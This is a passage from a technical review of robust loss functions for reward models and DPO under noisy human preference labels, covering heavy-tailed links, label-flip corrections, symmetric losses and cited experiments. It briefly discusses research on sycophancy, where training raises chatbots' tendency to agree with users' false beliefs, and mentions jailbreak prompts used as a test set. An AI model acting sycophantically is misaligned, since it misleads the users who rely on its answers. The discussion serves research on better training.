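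With few labels, the unbiased correction can also lead a flexible network to exaggerate margins, because the loss for a pair with a single label falls without limit as the margin grows. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by assuming that the network's outputs are bounded. They estimate that the method needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as ordinary training on clean data. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on another robust method, cites noise levels of 20–40% from earlier studies, at which the correction would need about 3 to 25 times as many labels.

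Chowdhury and colleagues say that their guarantees extend to other links, but only where $-\log F$ curves upwards at every margin the model can produce. The normal link meets this condition at all margins. At matched scale, the Cauchy loss curves upwards only above a margin of about −0.5, and the Student-t loss with three degrees of freedom only above about −1.7. For heavy-tailed links, the guarantees therefore cover only models that never make confident predictions.

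The floor, label smoothing and the unbiased correction all require the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that it is known, and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. A wrong value can distort the fitted margins. If the model with a floor assumes 5% flips when the true rate is 10%, its best-fitting margins are 1.65, 1.65 and 2.56, so the two short ones add up to 29% more than the long one. If it assumes 12%, no finite margin fits the outer pair, because the better response wins 88.6% of the time and the model allows at most 88%. A heavy-tailed link doesn't need a flip rate, though choosing $\nu$ involves a similar guess.

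All three also assume that every pair has the same flip rate. This is reasonable when the flips come from a faulty interface, or from labellers who favour the response on the left when software randomizes the positions. It is less reasonable for honest mistakes because, as Nishimori and colleagues note, labellers are more likely to mislabel similar responses than distinct ones.

Experiments with the unbiased correction have given conflicting results. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue the openings of film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. After reinforcement learning, the average true reward was 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. With DPO, the scores were 0.88 for the ordinary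 loss, 0.83 for label smoothing and 0.99 for the unbiased correction.

Nishimori and colleagues tested the same losses on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and gave the unbiased correction the true flip rate. With 40% of labels flipped, the model trained with the correction beat the reference responses 79.7% of the time on HH-RLHF, compared with 79.6% for ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback the figures were 55.2% and 55.5%. The correction may have made little difference because random flips shrink margins much more than they change rankings, so undoing the shrinkage may not improve the responses much.

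### Labellers who are not equally careful

Labellers who differ in how careful they are give the best theoretical argument for a Student-t link. Suppose the noise in each comparison is normal, but its spread varies. Let $\tau$ be one over the variance, so that a high $\tau$ means a careful comparison, and let $\tau$ follow a gamma distribution with shape and rate both equal to $\nu/2$. Averaging over $\tau$, the noise difference $y$ has a density proportional to

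$$\int_0^\infty \tau^{1/2}e^{-\tau y^2/2}\;\tau^{\nu/2-1}e^{-\nu\tau/2}\,d\tau \;\propto\; \Big(1+\frac{y^2}{\nu}\Big)^{-(\nu+1)/2}.$$

This is the Student-t density with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, which is the Cauchy density when $\nu = 1$. The general idea is familiar in statistics. *Scaled Link Functions and Generalized Likelihood Inferences for Heterogeneous Binary Response Data* (1994) notes that links with an adjustable scale arise naturally when the hidden quantities behind yes-or-no responses differ in spread.

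The derivation also shows how much care must vary across comparisons to produce a given tail. With $\nu = 3$, the noisiest tenth of comparisons have at least 3.3 times the spread of the most careful tenth. For the Cauchy link, the ratio is at least 13. A factor of three seems plausible for a mixed group of online workers, but a factor of 13 means that many comparisons are close to coin flips. Variation in care doesn't always produce a heavy tail. If the variance follows an exponential distribution, the result is the Laplace link, whose tail is only exponential.

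The model with a floor can be described the same way. Suppose a labeller's spread is normally fixed but becomes infinite when the labeller isn't reading. Some choices are then coin flips, so the upset probability never falls to zero. A Student-t link therefore suits labellers whose attention varies by degrees, while a floor suits those who either read properly or don't read at all.

The argument requires the spread to be drawn afresh for each comparison, independently of the pair. That might hold for one person whose attention drifts, but a careless labeller usually stays careless. If a project has 40 labellers with fixed spreads and assigns them at random, the link for the pooled data is an average of 40 normal curves. This average can resemble a Student-t curve at moderate margins, but far enough out its tail falls as fast as that of the least careful labeller's normal curve.

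The pooled link also ignores who gave each label. Several absurd choices by one labeller are a reason to doubt that labeller's other choices, but a Student-t link treats each label as if it came from a different person. If the dataset records who labelled what, estimating a separate spread for each labeller makes better use of the data.

How questions are assigned to labellers also matters. If the careless labellers handle all the medical questions, a single link will shrink the reward differences in medicine relative to those in other subjects. The same happens if a subject is hard for everyone, because every comparison in it then has a large spread and there is no averaging within a pair.

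### Labellers who want different things

Differences of taste are harder to handle because there may be no single right reward to recover. If a minority's preferences are the opposite of the majority's on every pair, its labels look like random flips. A model with a floor would then recover the majority's rewards at full strength and treat the minority's labels as errors.

Usually groups agree on some pairs and disagree on others, and the fit has to aggregate their votes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how the logistic link does this. Suppose labellers compare all pairs equally often, data are unlimited, and each response has its own reward. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of labels that favour $a$ over $c$. At the best fit,

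$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_c) = \sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)\quad\text{for every response } a,$$

so each response's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted total, so the rewards rank responses by how often they win overall. Social choice theorists call this voting rule the Borda count.

Other links do not follow it. For a general link, each term in the balance is multiplied by the factor from the derivative at the start of this section:

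$$\sum_{c\neq a}\frac{f(r_a-r_c)}{F(r_a-r_c)\,F(r_c-r_a)}\,\big[F(r_a-r_c)-p(a,c)\big]=0.$$

This factor is constant only for the logistic link, so only the logistic fit depends solely on win totals. Under the Cauchy link at matched scale, the factor is 1 for responses with equal rewards, 0.49 at a difference of 2 and 0.26 at a difference of 4. The Cauchy fit therefore gives less weight to comparisons between responses whose fitted rewards are far apart.

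An example that Siththaranjan and colleagues use for another purpose shows the effect. Response $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ with 60% of the votes, and $b$ beats $c$ with 90%. The win totals are 1.2 for $a$ and 1.3 for $b$, so the logistic link ranks $b$ first, even though a majority prefers $a$ to each of the others. A Cauchy link gives $a$ and $b$ exactly equal rewards. If $b$ beats $c$ with 85% instead, $b$ still has more wins, 1.25 to 1.2, but the two links disagree:

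| Link | Reward of $a$ | Reward of $b$ | Reward of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Cauchy | 1.11 | 1.08 | 0 |

The Cauchy link ranks $a$ first because it gives less weight to $b$'s lopsided win over $c$. This makes it a different voting rule, but no more accurate. Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses, which one could reasonably want from a chatbot used by everyone. Choosing a link therefore also means choosing whose preferences count, and developers who adopt a heavy-tailed link to protect against errors may not notice that they are making the second choice.

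The example also contradicts the theorem on calibrated losses. The majority preferences have a consistent order, $a$ over $b$ over $c$, and the logistic loss is calibrated, yet the rewards that minimise it rank $b$ first. The swap argument doesn't apply because $a$ beats $b$ but does worse than $b$ against $c$.

No link can guarantee rewards that rank responses by their average benefit to users. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses and two equally large groups. Let $a$ be worth 0 to everyone. In one population, $b$ is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the rest, so $b$ is better on average. In another, $b$ is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so $a$ is better on average. Exactly half of the labels favour $b$ in both populations, so no method that uses only the choices can tell the populations apart.

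They do find that the logistic fit ranks responses by their average value if people's valuations of each response vary around its average independently and in the same way for every response. The variation can have almost any distribution, including a heavy-tailed one. So with balanced data, heavy-tailed noise alone is not a reason to give up the logistic link if only the order matters.

The choice of link can affect the average rewards of groups of responses more than the order of individual responses. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's false belief. They show that light optimization increases sycophancy on a prompt if the responses that agree with the user have a higher average reward than those that correct the user. When the link can reproduce the recorded probabilities, the difference between these averages is the mean of $F^{-1}(p)$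 over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, where $p$ is the probability that the agreeing response is preferred. They note that a few pairs with a strong preference for one kind of response can outweigh many with a slight preference for the other.

A heavy-tailed link gives lopsided defeats much more weight than a logistic link does. Suppose labellers compare one agreeing response with ten equally common corrections. It beats nine of them with 60% of the votes and wins only 5% against the tenth. The average reward difference is +0.07 under the logistic link, so training would favour agreement, but −0.43 under the Cauchy link, so training would favour correction. Here the Cauchy result seems preferable, but the link would give the same extra weight to any near-unanimous preference, including a shared prejudice.

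This effect is consistent with the Cauchy link giving lopsided comparisons less weight when the fit has to compromise. The three-response example requires such a compromise because other comparisons constrain the rewards. In the ten-correction example, none do, so the link can fit every probability exactly, which requires an enormous margin for the near-unanimous comparison.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to let the model represent disagreement. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ instead of a single reward, and uses the loss

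$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right).$$

The link is normal, with a width that depends on the two responses being compared, so a controversial response can have a wide spread without changing the tail for comparisons that don't involve it. A variant replaces the normal distribution with probabilities on ten fixed reward levels.

They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. They first had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data so that the prompt would not reveal which standard applied. They then measured how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. An ordinary reward model did so 25% of the time. The ten-level version did so 32% of the time when it ranked responses by their average score, but 13% when it ranked them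 by the bottom 1% of their score distribution, so that a response had to be acceptable by both standards. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

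## What have experiments with heavy-tailed links shown?

Nobody seems to have published a reward model trained on human comparisons with a Cauchy, Student-t or similar link. The evidence comes from regression and simple classifiers, where heavy-tailed links have often reduced the damage from gross errors but rarely removed it. These results are relevant because a linear reward model is a regression in which the label is the outcome, the difference between the two responses' features is the predictor, and the link converts the predictor into a probability of the label.

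### The Student-t link in regression

Liu (2004), in *Robit Regression*, proposed the Student-t link as a robust alternative to logistic and probit regression. Its robustness depends on the degrees of freedom. With seven degrees of freedom, the Student-t link is nearly identical to the logistic. At matched scale, it gives the lower-reward response an 11.8% chance of winning at a reward difference of 2, compared with 11.9% for the logistic, and both links give 1.8% at a difference of 4. They differ clearly only at larger reward differences. At a difference of 8, the Student-t link gives 0.063% and the logistic gives 0.034%.

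At a margin of −5, the comparison weight is 0.50 with three degrees of freedom and 0.90 with seven, not far below the logistic weight of 0.99. We would therefore learn little about heavy tails from an experiment that used seven or more degrees of freedom, whatever its result.

### Extreme features in graded data

Momozaki and Nakagawa ran simulations that show what the Cauchy link can do and where it fails. Each simulated dataset had 200 observations, each assigned one of five ordered grades. The grade depended on a continuous feature with a standard deviation of 1, a yes-or-no feature, their interaction and random noise. They then replaced the continuous feature in 5% or 10% of the observations with a value near 20 and left the grades unchanged. These outliers therefore have extreme feature values (high leverage) rather than flipped labels. In a reward model, the nearest equivalent is an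 ordinary preference attached to a response with a very unusual property.

They fitted each dataset by maximum likelihood, once with the link that matched the noise and once with the Cauchy link. They also used the density-power divergence, an alternative to maximum likelihood that gives little weight to observations that are improbable under the model. The table shows how often each fit predicted the right grade for new observations without outliers, averaged over 1,000 datasets.

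| Noise | Outliers | Matching link | Cauchy link | Density-power divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 68.5% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| Normal | 5% | 41.6% | 57.8% | 68.3% |
| Normal | 10% | 42.1% | 43.4% | 68.1% |
| Logistic | 0% | 54.4% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Logistic | 5% | 38.2% | 47.0% | 54.2% |
| Logistic | 10% | 37.5% | 37.4% | 53.7% |
| Gumbel | 0% | 66.4% | 66.1% | 66.3% |
| Gumbel | 5% | 50.4% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
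| Gumbel | 10% | 50.9% | 50.9% | 66.5% |

Without outliers, the Cauchy link lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With 5% outliers, it recovered roughly half of the accuracy that the matching link lost, but with 10% it recovered almost none.

The distance of the outliers also matters. When Momozaki and Nakagawa placed 5% of them near 5 instead of 20, with normal noise, the Cauchy link scored 67.2% and the matching link 51.2%. Near 10, the scores were 66.7% and 43.0%. The Cauchy link therefore handled a few moderately extreme observations well. That may be the more realistic case for a neural reward model, because the lengths of its hidden states stay within narrow bands.

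On the clean data with normal noise, the Cauchy link gave estimates of every coefficient and cutpoint that were about 2.5 to 2.6 times the true value. A factor of 1.25 arises because the standard normal curve is steeper at zero than the standard Cauchy curve. The remaining factor of about 2 is the same inflation that the Cauchy link causes with clean comparisons. The inflation is nearly uniform, so it hardly affects predictions.

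### Why bounded influence was not enough

The Cauchy link can bound the influence of each outlier and still collapse at 10%, because an influence function describes only what happens when the share of outliers is tiny. Comparing the total loss of two fits, one that uses the continuous feature and one that ignores it, helps explain what happens at larger shares.

In the data with normal noise, an outlier with a feature value of 20 and a middle grade has a loss of about 1,200 under the normal link and the true coefficients. Ignoring the feature would raise the total loss on 200 clean observations by only about 160. One outlier can therefore outweigh all the clean data, and in the simulations the feature's coefficient fell from 2.5 to almost zero.

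Under the Cauchy link, the same outlier has a loss of about 9. By a rough calculation, ignoring the feature lowers the loss by about 6 per outlier on average, or about 125 for 20 outliers, and raises the total loss on the other 180 observations by about 130. The two fits then have about the same total loss, which explains why the Cauchy link fails at around 10% outliers.

At 5%, using the feature gives a clearly lower total loss, but the results were still erratic. The average coefficient was close to the true 2.5, but its standard deviation across datasets was 1.9, about twice its value on clean data. Some fits were far too high and others far too low, so their errors largely cancelled in the average. Some of these fits may have stopped at the worse of two solutions, which can happen because the Cauchy loss is not convex.

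This matters for reward models because even a slowly growing loss can add up over many comparisons. A few absurd comparisons won't overturn a Cauchy fit, but a large enough group that all err in the same direction can. This could happen if a software bug affects every response of one type.

### A Bayesian version

Momozaki and Nakagawa (2023), in *Robustness of Bayesian ordinal response model against outliers via divergence approach*, repeated the exercise with Bayesian inference, which produces a posterior distribution over the coefficients instead of a single best fit. They prove that outliers, however extreme, keep some influence on the posterior under any link. Like their earlier theorem, the proof works for middle grades, because it approximates a grade's probability by the grade's width times the noise density.

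For Student-t links, however, a short argument gives the same conclusion with two options. Suppose the model has one positive coefficient $\beta$, and a label contradicts a feature difference of size $K$. For large $K$, the probability of that label is about

$$c\,(K\beta)^{-\nu} = c\,K^{-\nu}\,\beta^{-\nu}.$$

The factor $cK^{-\nu}$ doesn't depend on $\beta$, so it drops out of the posterior. The factor $\beta^{-\nu}$ remains, so an absurd label still shifts the posterior toward smaller coefficients, and this effect stays bounded but doesn't fade as $K$ grows. Under the logistic link the corresponding factor is $e^{-K\beta}$, whose effect in the same direction strengthens without limit as $K$ grows.

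Their simulations used the same design and measured how often a 95% interval contained the true coefficient. The table shows the results for two kinds of noise.

| Noise | Outliers | Matching link | Cauchy link | Density-power divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 93.7% | 29.3% | 91.7% |
| Normal | 5% | 48.3% | 31.2% | 93.3% |
| Normal | 10% | 33.3% | 31.1% | 92.2% |
| Logistic | 0% | 95.3% | 91.0% | 95.0% |
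| Logistic | 5% | 62.3% | 67.7% | 93.7% |
| Logistic | 10% | 50.6% | 53.7% | 92.8% |

The Cauchy link's low 29.3% on clean data mostly reflects the stretched scale, since an interval centered on 2.5 times the true value will usually miss it. The rows for logistic noise allow a fairer comparison, because the Cauchy coefficients there are too large by a factor of only about 1.2. With outliers, the Cauchy link improved on the logistic link by just three to five points.

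### One temperature for the tail, another for the loss

Machine-learning researchers reached heavy-tailed links by a different route. Ding and Vishwanathan (2010), in *t-Logistic Regression*, replaced the exponential function inside logistic regression with one that has a heavier tail. Amid and Warmuth (2017), in *Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence*, then changed the logarithm in the loss as well. Both changes use a generalized logarithm and its inverse, each controlled by a "temperature" $t$:

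$$\log_t x = \frac{x^{1-t}-1}{1-t}, \qquad \exp_t x = \big[1+(1-t)x\big]_+^{1/(1-t)}.$$

The subscript $+$ means that a negative value in the brackets becomes zero. As $t$ approaches 1, both functions approach the ordinary logarithm and exponential. With two classes and a margin $z$, the model and its loss are

$$F(z) = \exp_{t_2}\!\big(\tfrac{z}{2} - G(z)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log_{t_1} F(z),$$

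where $G(z)$ is whatever number makes $F(z)$ and $F(-z)$ add up to 1. Setting both temperatures to 1 gives ordinary logistic regression.

The second temperature, $t_2$, controls the tail of the probabilities. When it lies between 1 and 2, $F(-u)$ falls like $u^{-1/(t_2-1)}$ for large $u$, as does the tail of a Student-t distribution with $1/(t_2-1)$ degrees of freedom. Amid and Warmuth set $t_2 = 1.6$, which corresponds to 1.67 degrees of freedom and gives a slightly lighter tail than the Cauchy's. The t-logistic method keeps $t_1 = 1$, so it is maximum likelihood with a heavy-tailed link.

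The first temperature, $t_1$, controls whether the loss is bounded. If it is below 1, the loss can never exceed $1/(1-t_1)$, which is 2.5 for their choice of $t_1 = 0.6$. Differentiating the loss shows the effect on the weight of a comparison:

$$F(z)^{1-t_1}\,\frac{f(z)}{F(z)}.$$

The second factor is the usual comparison weight, and the first shrinks it further when the recorded label is improbable. With both temperatures, the weight falls like $u^{-5/3}$ instead of $u^{-1}$. An outlier's influence then returns to zero even if its gradient grows in proportion to the margin. This is impossible with the Student-t and Cauchy links under maximum likelihood.

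The bounded loss distorts the fitted probabilities. If 80% of people prefer a response, the best fit with $t_1 = 0.6$ gives it a probability of 91%. The distortion never moves a probability across one half, so the preferred option stays the same. Amid, Warmuth and colleagues (2019) later removed this distortion in *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences* and used the two temperatures in deep networks that classify images.

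### Flipped labels on easy examples

Amid and Warmuth's experiments are more relevant to the question about labellers than the regression studies are, because they involved flipped labels. Amid and Warmuth trained linear classifiers on six standard datasets, including two of handwritten digits and one of handwritten letters, and flipped 10% of the training labels in one of two ways. The first was uniform, with every label equally likely to be flipped. For the second, they fitted logistic regression to the clean labels and then flipped labels at random, with much higher probabilities for examples with large margins. The table below gives accuracy on the test data.

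| Dataset | Uniform flips: logistic | Uniform flips: t-logistic | Uniform flips: two-temperature | Easy flips: logistic | Easy flips: t-logistic | Easy flips: two-temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice | 84.7% | 83.8% | 84.4% | 78.5% | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| SVMguide | 93.8% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 80.3% | 93.8% | 96.1% |
| Mushrooms | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| MNIST | 87.1% | 87.6% | 87.7% | 85.5% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
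| USPS | 87.7% | 87.7% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| Letters | 75.0% | 75.8% | 75.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% | 76.1% |

Comparing logistic with t-logistic regression nearly isolates the effect of the heavy tail. When labels were flipped uniformly at random, the heavy tail added 0.4 percentage points on average. When the flips were on easy examples, it added 3.1, but most of that came from SVMguide. The average gain on the other five datasets was 1.0, and on Mushrooms the heavier tail made results worse. The larger average gain with flips on easy examples is roughly what the theory predicts, since those flips produce many outliers and uniform flips produce few.

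Logistic regression also did worse on all six datasets when the flips fell on easy examples. Wu found the opposite for reward models, perhaps because Wu's swaps left no correct labels among the easiest pairs, while Amid and Warmuth's flips left many.

Bounding the loss as well improved accuracy under easy flips by another 1.4 points on average, with a gain on every dataset. Separately, Amid and Warmuth added large random noise to the features of up to half the training examples. The two-temperature method stayed accurate, while the others deteriorated quickly, though t-logistic regression deteriorated somewhat less than the rest. Amid and Warmuth concluded that a non-convex loss is crucial for resisting both kinds of noise.

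The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The t-logistic loss is already non-convex, so the extra gain seems to come from the bound or from the faster decline in weight. They also report no results for a bounded loss with an ordinary tail ($t_1 = 0.6$, $t_2 = 1$), so it is unclear whether the heavy tail still helps once the loss is bounded.

Unlike a linear classifier, a large network trained for many passes can also memorize its training labels. Once it has learned a wrong label, that example's margin is positive and the tail of the link no longer affects it. A reward model trained for a single pass has less opportunity to memorize, so the linear results are somewhat more relevant to it than to networks trained for longer.

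### Three recent studies of preference learning

More recent work on preferences has considered heavy tails but has not tested a heavy-tailed link on a reward model. One study changed the noise, another removed the link from the method, and a third gave the loss for other links.

In *ADPO*, Wang (2025) changed the noise but kept the loss logistic, or used its equivalent for ranking several items at once. Small networks learned to choose among four items whose true rewards came from another small network. In one set of tests, Wang added Cauchy noise to those rewards before deriving the training preferences. The score was the average probability that the trained network gave to the best item, which would be 0.25 by chance.

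At the heaviest Cauchy noise, the method labelled standard DPO scored 0.51. Wang's method, which measures each item's log-probability relative to a reference model, scored 0.71 to 0.72 when trained on pairs and 0.74 when trained on whole lists. The comparison is less favourable to Wang's method than it looks, because the baseline left out the reference model that ordinary DPO uses. Wang also trained the reference model on clean data first, which gave the method information that the baseline lacked. Its advantage was similar when 20% of the labels were flipped instead, at about 0.71 against 0.55, so it had little to do with heavy tails.

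Wang's data would have suited a test of the Cauchy link very well. When Wang turned the noisy rewards into win-or-lose labels, the preferences followed a Cauchy link exactly, because the difference between two Cauchy noise terms is also Cauchy. At the heaviest noise, the worse of two items won 25% of the time when the true rewards differed by 2, and still won 8% of the time when they differed by 8. The logistic loss was wrong for these labels, and replacing it with the Cauchy loss would have taken a small code change.

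Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid choosing a link. Their algorithm makes a small random change to a policy, generates behaviour from the old and new versions, and asks for several preferences between the two. It then moves the policy in the direction of the change if the majority favours the new version, and in the opposite direction otherwise. Because it uses only the winner of the vote, it doesn't need to convert a preference probability into a reward difference. Zhang and Ying report that the method is robust when the link is misspecified.

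Their guarantee requires the true link to be smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero. The Cauchy and Student-t links meet these conditions, and any link that meets them still does after random flips, which only reduce the slope at zero. In the part of their convergence rate that depends on voting, offsetting a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many votes. The unbiased correction increases the number of labels needed by the same factor.

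The method needs new preferences at every step, so it can't use an existing dataset with one label per pair, the kind most reward models learn from. The result shows that an algorithm can work without a link if labels are plentiful, but it gives no guidance on choosing a link when labels are scarce.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, comes closest to the missing method. An appendix writes the DPO loss for a general link as

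$$-\log F(\beta\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities since the start of training. Kruzhilov names the Laplace link and Student-t links with more than one degree of freedom as examples. But the paper is about how $\beta$ affects the speed of training, and its training runs on preference data use the logistic loss.

Kruzhilov leaves out the Cauchy link because its noise has no finite mean. The lack of a finite mean is a reason to doubt the usual interpretation of the noise, but one can still train with the link because computing the loss requires only $F$.

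The formula also shows why a heavy-tailed link might have no visible effect in DPO. The tail matters only when $\beta\Delta$ is well below zero. With the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of −5 requires $\Delta = -50$, meaning training has made the rejected response $e^{50}$ times more likely relative to the preferred one. If training rarely moves the model that far against a label, the logistic and Student-t losses will behave alike on nearly all labels.

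### A test that would settle the matter

A direct test would train the same reward model with four losses, one each for the logistic link, the logistic link with a floor, the Student-t link and the Cauchy link. The links need matched scales, and the Student-t should have about three degrees of freedom so that it differs enough from the logistic. Each loss also needs its own learning rate, because a link that gives labels less weight slows training, and slower training could be mistaken for robustness.

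The true rewards should be known. Aouad and colleagues' approach, with a large reward model in place of the labeller, would work here. The experimenters could then corrupt the labels in several ways:

- no corruption, to show what a heavier tail costs when labels are correct;
- 20% of all labels flipped at random;
- 2% of all labels flipped, all of them in the third of pairs with the largest true reward differences;
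- 2% of all labels flipped, all of them in the third with the smallest differences.

Flips on easy pairs would reverse only 6% of the labels in the easy third of the data, and a heavy-tailed link should help most in this case. Flips on the closest pairs serve as a control because they produce few outliers. If the Student-t link did just as well against these flips, its advantage would have to come from something other than its tail, such as a better learning rate.

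The experimenters should also record the margin of each flipped label when training reaches it. If most of these margins are close to zero, where all the links give similar weights, the experiment can't distinguish the links.

The differences may be small, so the test set has to be large. If two reward models disagree on 10% of 8,552 test pairs, the number used in Wu's experiments, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.34 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a gain of one point, the typical gain from t-logistic regression against easy flips. This figure doesn't include variation between training runs, so each condition would need several runs. Overall accuracy also might not reveal damage in one area, so the test should also measure the true reward of the response that each model picks from a large set.

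Artificial flips are not human mistakes, so a second stage could use a dataset in which several people judged each pair. The reward models would train on one randomly chosen label per pair and then predict the majority verdict on new pairs. If a heavy-tailed link improved those predictions mainly where the majority was large, that would be good evidence that the link protects against real labelling errors.

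## How do heavy-tailed links compare with other robust losses?

A heavy-tailed link replaces the logistic curve but keeps maximum likelihood. Its loss therefore still grows without limit, and a large enough group of wrong labels can outweigh the right ones. Most alternatives either drop the log loss or keep the logistic curve and add a model of the errors. Several of them reduce the weight of an outlying label much further than the Cauchy link does.

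### Losses that random flips cannot bias

Nishimori and colleagues recommend symmetric losses, for which $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ equals the same constant $K$ at every margin. If labels flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, a comparison whose correct label has margin $z$ contributes on average

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon K.$$

The flips multiply the loss by one constant and add another. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below 50%, neither change affects which rewards minimize the total loss. This holds even when the margins of overlapping pairs have to add up, the case in which flips distort the logistic and Cauchy fits. The developer doesn't need to know the flip rate.

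No loss of the form $-\log F$ is symmetric, because the sum $-\log F(z)-\log F(-z)$ is not constant. It is $2\log 2$ at a margin of zero and grows without limit as $z$ increases, since $F(-z)$ falls to zero.

A symmetric loss also can't be convex unless it is a straight line. If $\ell(z)$ is convex, then $K-\ell(-z)$ is concave, and symmetry makes the two equal. The straight-line version, called the unhinged loss, is $1-z$. It gives every label the same weight and can always fall further if the rewards grow. The two symmetric losses that worked best for Nishimori and colleagues are not convex:

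- The sigmoid loss is $1/(1+e^{z})$. Its weight is $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$, which falls exponentially at large negative margins.
- The ramp loss falls in a straight line from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of 1, and is flat elsewhere. A label with a margin below −1 has no weight at all.

With a symmetric loss, however, the sizes of the rewards no longer reliably measure how strongly people prefer a response. If the recorded labels favour response A with probability $p$, the average loss is $(2p-1)\,\ell(z)+(1-p)K$. Whenever $p$ is above one half, the average sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin $z$ grows, whether $p$ is 51% or 99%. In practice training stops at a finite margin, but its size depends on the network and the training time as well as on the strength of the preference. This is a drawback for reinforcement learning, which depends on the sizes of the rewards.

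Symmetric losses also aggregate disagreements differently. In the earlier example, where a majority prefers response $a$ to both $b$ and $c$, the logistic link ranks $b$ first because $b$ has the most total wins. The sigmoid loss ranks $a$ first because it follows the majority on each pair whenever the majorities form a consistent order.

The immunity holds only if the flip rate is the same for every pair. If the rate varies, each pair's loss is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is that pair's flip rate, so error-prone pairs count for less, and any pair with a flip rate above 50% trains the model in the wrong direction.

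Nishimori and colleagues allow the flip rate to depend on whether the first or the second response is better, and prove that this is equivalent to a uniform rate. Their motivating example is a labeller who favours GPT-4 over GPT-3 regardless of quality. But the equivalence holds only if a response's position is independent of its content. If GPT-4's answer always came first, this labeller would make errors only on pairs where GPT-3 had written the better answer, so the flip rate would depend on the pair.

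### Digit images and chatbots

Nishimori and colleagues first tested these losses on pairs of handwritten digits. Each image's reward was the digit it showed, and the labels followed the logistic curve before any were flipped. They trained a small network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes and measured how often it gave the larger digit the higher reward.

| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
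| Logistic | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% | 82.2% | 70.8% |

Performance with the sigmoid and ramp losses still fell by more than 20 points at a flip rate of 40%, because their immunity to flips assumes unlimited data, and 10,000 pairs are too few to average out so many flips.

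This test suits robust losses unusually well. About 30% of random digit pairs differ by more than 4, so many of the flips are gross errors. The network also trains for a hundred passes, which gives it time to memorize wrong labels. This probably explains why it lost 9 points with the logistic loss at a flip rate of 10%, while Wu's larger reward model lost only 0.9.

The gains on language models were smaller. Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answers better than reference responses.

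| Loss | HH-RLHF: no flips | HH-RLHF: 40% | UltraFeedback: no flips | UltraFeedback: 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

At 40% flips, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. But more than half of each lead was present with no added flips. The original datasets may contain enough errors to explain this, or the sigmoid loss may help for reasons unrelated to errors. The ten random seeds behind each figure varied only the sampled answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much results differ between training runs.

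ROPO's loss is a weighted sum of the logistic and sigmoid losses. At very negative margins, the sigmoid part adds almost nothing to a label's weight, so the weight levels off at the logistic part's share. The full ROPO method also filters out suspicious comparisons and uses rejection sampling. Nishimori and colleagues left out both steps to isolate the effect of the loss.

### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues reached a similar loss from a different starting point. Maximum likelihood makes the model match the data in KL divergence, which is sensitive to wrong labels because an improbable label has a very large log loss. Hölder-DPO replaces it with the density-power divergence, the measure that Momozaki and Nakagawa used for graded data. If $F=\sigma(z)$ is the probability of the recorded choice, each comparison contributes

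$$-(1+\gamma)\,F^{\gamma}+\gamma\,F^{1+\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ controls the robustness. The weight of the comparison is then

$$\gamma(1+\gamma)\,F^{\gamma}(1-F)^2.$$

The ordinary logistic weight is $1-F$. The factor $F^{\gamma}$ shrinks it when the model assigns the recorded choice a low probability, so the weight falls like $e^{\gamma z}$ at large negative margins.

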